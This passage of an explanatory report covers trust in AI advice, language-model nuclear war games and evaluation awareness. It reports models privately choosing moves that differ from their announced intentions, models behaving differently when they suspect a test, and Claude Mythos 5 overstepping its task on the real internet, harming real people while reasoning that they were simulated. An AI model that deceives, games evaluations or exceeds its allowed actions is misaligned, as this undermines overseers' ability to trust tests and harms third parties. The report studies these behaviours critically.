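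Awareness is a low standard, since Skitka's students and the doctors in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after their training. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, the Act also requires, with some exceptions, that two people separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. A second crew member did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiment, but those crews worked together, so separate checks might work better.

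The trading agents that worry the Bank of England mostly fall outside these duties, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and some insurance but not trading. The rules on algorithmic trading apply instead. They concern limits, alerts and kill functions rather than the judgement of the person monitoring the trading.

### What a sandbox could measure

None of these schemes requires firms to measure whether users' trust is calibrated. A firm can complete a sandbox test without knowing how often its staff accept good recommendations or reject bad ones. Customer complaints and default rates don't measure this, because they combine the system's errors with the staff's.

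The measurement is difficult with real customers because a lender sees outcomes only for the people it accepted. If its AI recommends refusing a loan and the officer agrees, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. A hospital likewise sees only the effect of the dose the doctor gave.

A lender in AI Live Testing could avoid part of this problem by testing its officers on 200 past loans, half of them repaid and half not, with the outcomes removed. Officers would first judge each file alone and then see a recommendation, which would be wrong in 40 cases chosen to resemble the system's real mistakes. If an officer accepted 90% of the good advice and 85% of the bad advice that contradicted their first answer, they would be adding little protection. The test would still leave out everyone the lender had refused, and wrong recommendations about those applicants are the hardest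 to detect.

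## War games and tabletop exercises with language models

In a war game, players act as national leaders or commanders and decide what to do in an imagined conflict. Researchers have begun to have language models play these roles. A government that might consult a model in a real crisis can use such a game to learn what the model tends to recommend and what changes its recommendations. But no official receives advice in these experiments, so they don't test whether officials would follow good advice and reject bad advice.

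Researchers were concerned about escalation before the current models existed. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, cites a 2021 study in which war games with heavy computer automation were more likely to lead to nuclear use. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues then found in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Those models are long out of date, and a simplified game gives players little chance to build a reputation or exploit one.

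### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, designed a longer game. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. A turn went as follows:

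1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own ability to judge such things.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do, then privately chose an action, which could be different.
4. The program revealed both actions at once. The state with the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two.
5. Both states lost forces, and heavier fighting cost them more.

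A state won outright if it led by five points of territory. Otherwise, the state that was ahead when time ran out won. The models chose from 30 actions and saw only a description of each, while the program compared the actions using values the models could not see.

| Type of action | Number | Hidden values | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | −95 to −5 | Surrender, withdrawal, a symbolic gesture of restraint |
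| Status quo | 1 | 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| Pressure without nuclear weapons | 11 | 3 to 100 | Diplomatic protest, sanctions, all-out conventional war |
| Nuclear threshold | 5 | 125 to 450 | Saying that nuclear weapons are under consideration, a test explosion, one tactical strike |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | A strike on a base in the opponent's homeland, a threat to destroy its cities |
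| All-out nuclear war | 1 | 1000 | An attack on the capital and population centres |

Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," and added that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions.

### What counted as nuclear use

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the exception, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than saying it was considering nuclear weapons.

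The 95% covers every action with a value of 450 or more, including two threats: one to destroy the opponent's cities (850) and a final warning (950). A state that had threatened cities but fired nothing would therefore count as having used a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three threats of this kind that carried little weight because nobody had yet crossed the nuclear threshold. The label exaggerates the result somewhat, but even if all three threats came from separate games in which nobody later fired a nuclear weapon, 17 of the 21 games (81%) would still have involved nuclear use.

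A rate per game also makes the models seem more willing to fire than a rate per decision would. The average game had about 16 turns, or 31 actions across both sides. If each action had an independent 10% chance of reaching 450, about 96% of games would include at least one such action. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model chose actions at this level at most 11% of the time. Both rates are accurate, but an official deciding whether to take a model's advice in a particular case needs the rate per decision as well as the rate per game.

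The critique's main target is a rule about accidents. Once a state chose an action with a value of 125 or more, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more aggressive, and it never substituted a milder one. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those two games and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. The totals for each model include actions that accidents had made more aggressive, so they are a poor guide to which model would choose to go furthest.

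Under the accident rule, the program told a model when its own action had been accidental and prompted it to consider telling the opponent. No model ever explained that an escalation was unintended, and opponents treated accidents as deliberate.

### How the models differed

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
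| Won against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Reached 450 or more | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached 850 or more | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% (both by accident) |
| Action matched the announced intention | 72% | 50% | 75% |

Claude's actions usually matched its announcements when the stakes were low, but in the nuclear range they often went further. It repeatedly threatened cities but never attacked them. Gemini was unpredictable at every level.

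GPT-5.2 changed the most, reaching 450 in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline and in all eight of its appearances in games with one. In a 20-turn game in which each side believed that defeat would destroy its government, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns. On the 19th it ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it threatened.

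Gemini's trust in GPT-5.2 fit that model's average behaviour but not its behaviour under a deadline. An official who had consulted a model for months on slow-moving disputes could make the same mistake just before an ultimatum expires. Testers would therefore need to include deadlines.

Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so it is uncertain how much of the change came from the deadline itself. Two of the four scenarios with a deadline also threatened the state's survival, and no other scenario did. However, GPT-5.2 also escalated in the other two deadline scenarios, a race for mineral deposits and a territorial standoff, so the threat to survival can't be the whole explanation. Running the same scenario with and without a time limit would be an easy way to settle the question.

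### The same crisis for experts and models

Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have behaved better under the same rules. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared people with models in a different crisis. They recruited 214 people with national security backgrounds, organised them into 48 teams and asked them to advise the US president on a confrontation with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately. Each model wrote the discussion for a whole team of six and then stated the team's decisions.

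The teams chose from 21 possible actions over two moves. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models, chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. However, GPT-3.5 was more likely than the newer models to fire on Chinese vessels.

The models were sometimes more cautious than the experts. In the first move, all three were more likely to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI-enabled weapon select targets automatically. The game had no best answer, so a model that differed from the experts was not necessarily wrong.

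Instructions sometimes had surprising effects. The president's priorities were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Adding them to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels. The model may have given more weight to the first priority than to the last. An official who added a line about avoiding escalation would not necessarily get more cautious advice.

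The models were also poor substitutes for a group of human players. Their simulated players rarely disagreed, and describing all of them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the decisions. An organisation that used such a model to rehearse a debate among advisers would therefore see little disagreement. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may simulate debate better.

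In the same experiment, some teams read that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that its accuracy was low. The briefing also varied how well trained the crew was. Neither detail significantly changed what the human teams recommended, although experts with well-calibrated trust would normally give a less accurate weapon less freedom to act. But with only about 24 teams in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and the teams only read about the weapon's accuracy without seeing it succeed or fail.

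### Whether the rules caused the escalation

Payne's scenarios encouraged players to use nuclear weapons. The one about a feared first strike stated that success required decisive nuclear action, and another stated that three allies would reconsider their commitments if the state backed down. The rules gave territory to whichever state was more aggressive, and they counted an exchange as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A state that alone chose all-out war could therefore destroy its opponent's cities and win. These conditions make it less surprising that no model made a concession in about 650 actions.

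In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, report on war games in which AI players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words. Two nuclear powers with a border dispute avoided war, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that state to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

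League and Dawson suspect that the objective matters more than the model's disposition. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead blame training text that contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson concede that a few runs of three games cannot show which explanation is right. They propose keeping one model and one scenario fixed, then varying whether the players have an assigned goal and whether they choose from a menu. A few hundred runs should be enough.

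The rules cannot be the only cause of nuclear use, because GPT-5.2 mostly refrained from it in games where Claude, under the same rules, did not. The differences between models are therefore better evidence about the models than the 95% figure is, though each pair played only six games. It is also not very reassuring if models escalate only when given an objective, because officials who ask for advice in a crisis usually have one and could realistically ask a model to "resolve this dispute on our terms."

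Small changes in wording make the results even harder to interpret. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) expands its escalation scenarios with sentences that describe a threat to the nation's existence and mention a type of nuclear weapon. It never adds the threat alone, so it can't isolate the threat's effect.

People also behave differently in games than in real crises. League and Dawson note that war games give human players a strong bias towards action, since a player who does nothing gets little out of taking part. A fair comparison therefore is between models and people playing the same game, as in Lamparth and colleagues' study, not between models in a game and leaders in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Even that comparison can't establish how either would behave in a nuclear war, because nuclear powers have never fought one against each other.

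Running one model a thousand times gives a precise estimate of what that model does in that game, but it does not remove any bias that all the runs share. Researchers can compare a model's decisions with historical crises as an outside check, but the model may reproduce what happened from its training data. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, for example, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of the state of the simulated world.

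### When a model suspects a test

A model might also escalate because it recognises the crisis as fiction. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when researchers asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A game can therefore bring out choices that a model would refuse to discuss if an official asked directly. Payne recorded six kinds of data each turn, but none shows whether the models thought anything real was at stake.

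Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The model may state this suspicion in its written reasoning, or the suspicion may be detectable only in its internal activity. Predicting the model's conduct depends on whether it behaves the same way with and without the suspicion, a property known as evaluation invariance.

In one test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. AISI reported the result in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

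Considering the possibility is weaker than being convinced of it, and the 96% doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour or would behave worse in use. But it does leave very little evidence about how the model acts when the possibility hasn't occurred to it. In 1,000 cases, the model would not have considered it in only 40. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no failures in those 40 would rule out only failure rates above about 7.5%. Those cases might also differ in other ways, such as being simpler.

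Anthropic has some evidence that its models' behavior is affected when they suspect they are being tested. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a judging model linked Mythos's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. The post criticizes Anthropic for saying little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model's behavior better or worse.

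OpenAI found that models behaved worse when they suspected a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that examined whether six models respected warnings while doing programming work. The models respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test than in roughly comparable real use. They mentioned being tested in 57–84% of test cases and 5–24% of real ones.

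The models' success depended most on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they took the warnings for a trick. The exact gaps are uncertain because there were six models and the matching was approximate. Still, a model in a war game could similarly conclude that the researchers wanted to see bold strategy, or restraint, and play accordingly.

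More realistic scenarios will help only for a while. OpenAI says that each generation of models detects artificial details more easily, even in simulations built from real conversations, so a scenario that passes as real with one model may not with the next. Comparing tests with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, avoids part of this problem, but it requires ordinary use that resembles the test. Such use might include advice on border disputes, but hopefully not on nuclear war.

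A model can also make the reverse mistake and treat real people as part of a simulation. In a security test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had access to the real internet and took actions beyond the scope of its task. These actions affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It often went ahead even in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, and they advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence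 of a problem even when the model claims to think that nothing is real. The same advice applies to war games, because the model can't reliably tell when it is in one.

### What people gain from crisis exercises

Officials also rehearse emergencies, often in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through an imagined crisis without equipment or patients. Most evidence on whether these exercises work comes from health services. It concerns people's preparedness rather than their reliance on AI, but it shows how easily organisers can mistake participants' confidence for competence.

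*Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise* reports on trainee emergency doctors, 18 of whom took part in the exercise. Their confidence rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale, but their scores on a medical knowledge test did not detectably improve (63% before, 64% after). Everyone who answered the later survey called the exercise an effective way to learn.

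Only 13 people answered that survey, so the study could have missed a moderate gain in knowledge. Participants may also have learned something the test did not cover, such as whom to call first. But if confidence rises while ability stays the same, people may become less willing to ask for help or check a recommendation.

Infectious disease training has a longer record, and its evaluations also rely on self-assessment, with some exceptions. *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control*, a review of earlier studies, describes an American programme in which participants' average rating of their own skills rose from 2.2 to 4.0 out of 5. The average was 4.3 at a later follow-up, but only 59 of the 120 participants replied, and those who had found the programme useful may have been more likely to reply. In another programme, 817 people took a knowledge test before and after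 a course on emergency preparedness. Their average score rose from 72 to 94, although the test did not measure how well they would perform in an emergency.

It would be better to evaluate exercises by observing what people do. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* cites a study in which Syahirul Alim and colleagues combined knowledge tests before and after training, an observer's checklist during the exercise, and interviews. They concluded that the programme improved preparedness. A checklist from a single exercise can't show improvement without an earlier score to compare it with, so organisers would need to run a second exercise with a new scenario some months later. The review also lists shortages of staff, money and equipment among the reasons exercises go badly, which may explain why a short questionnaire is often the only measurement.

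The same methods would work for a ministry rehearsing with an AI adviser. The organisers could plant errors in the AI's advice, such as a misread satellite image, and have an observer record whether the team found them before acting.

### The false alarm of 1979

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), which warned the United States and Canada of missile attacks, displayed a simulation of a large Soviet attack on the United States as if it were real. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that a technician had put a training tape into a NORAD computer by mistake, and that the system then sent the false attack across the nuclear command network. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, calls the story of a wrong tape a distortion and says the data came from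 test software that simulated a Soviet attack. On either account, a simulation that should have been kept isolated reached the live warning system.

The crews who received the warning had no sign that it was an exercise, so their reactions are unusually good evidence of how people act when they think an attack may be real. Missile crews went on the highest alert, and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. The airborne command post, from which a president could direct a war, took off without the president. Six minutes later, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles and leaders decided not to retaliate, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The radar sites were not detecting an attack either.

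The check worked because the satellites and radars provided independent evidence, whereas the Patriot crew's query about the Tornado had mostly repeated the software's own evidence. Tension between the two countries was also fairly low in 1979, so some officials doubted the warning from the start. They might have believed it more readily during a confrontation like those in Payne's games.

Afterwards, NORAD introduced procedures to keep training tapes off the main system, which removed one source of false warnings. Worn-out computer chips caused further false warnings, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. GAO, Congress's auditor, said in its 1981 report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* that a programme to upgrade the computers, under way since 1966, had suffered delays, rising costs and inadequate performance.

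Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would stop them from getting out of control. Soviet leaders were less confident and complained of "extreme danger". Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, worried about complacency in handling false alerts, which he said were not rare. Each harmless false alarm leads people to doubt warnings and also gives them more reason to assume that somebody will catch the mistake in time.

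A language model summarising the simulated data in the warning network in 1979 would have reported a Soviet attack in fluent, consistent detail. Asking it for a second opinion would not have helped, because it would have read the same data. The officers needed the radar operators, who could tell them that their radars showed no incoming missiles.
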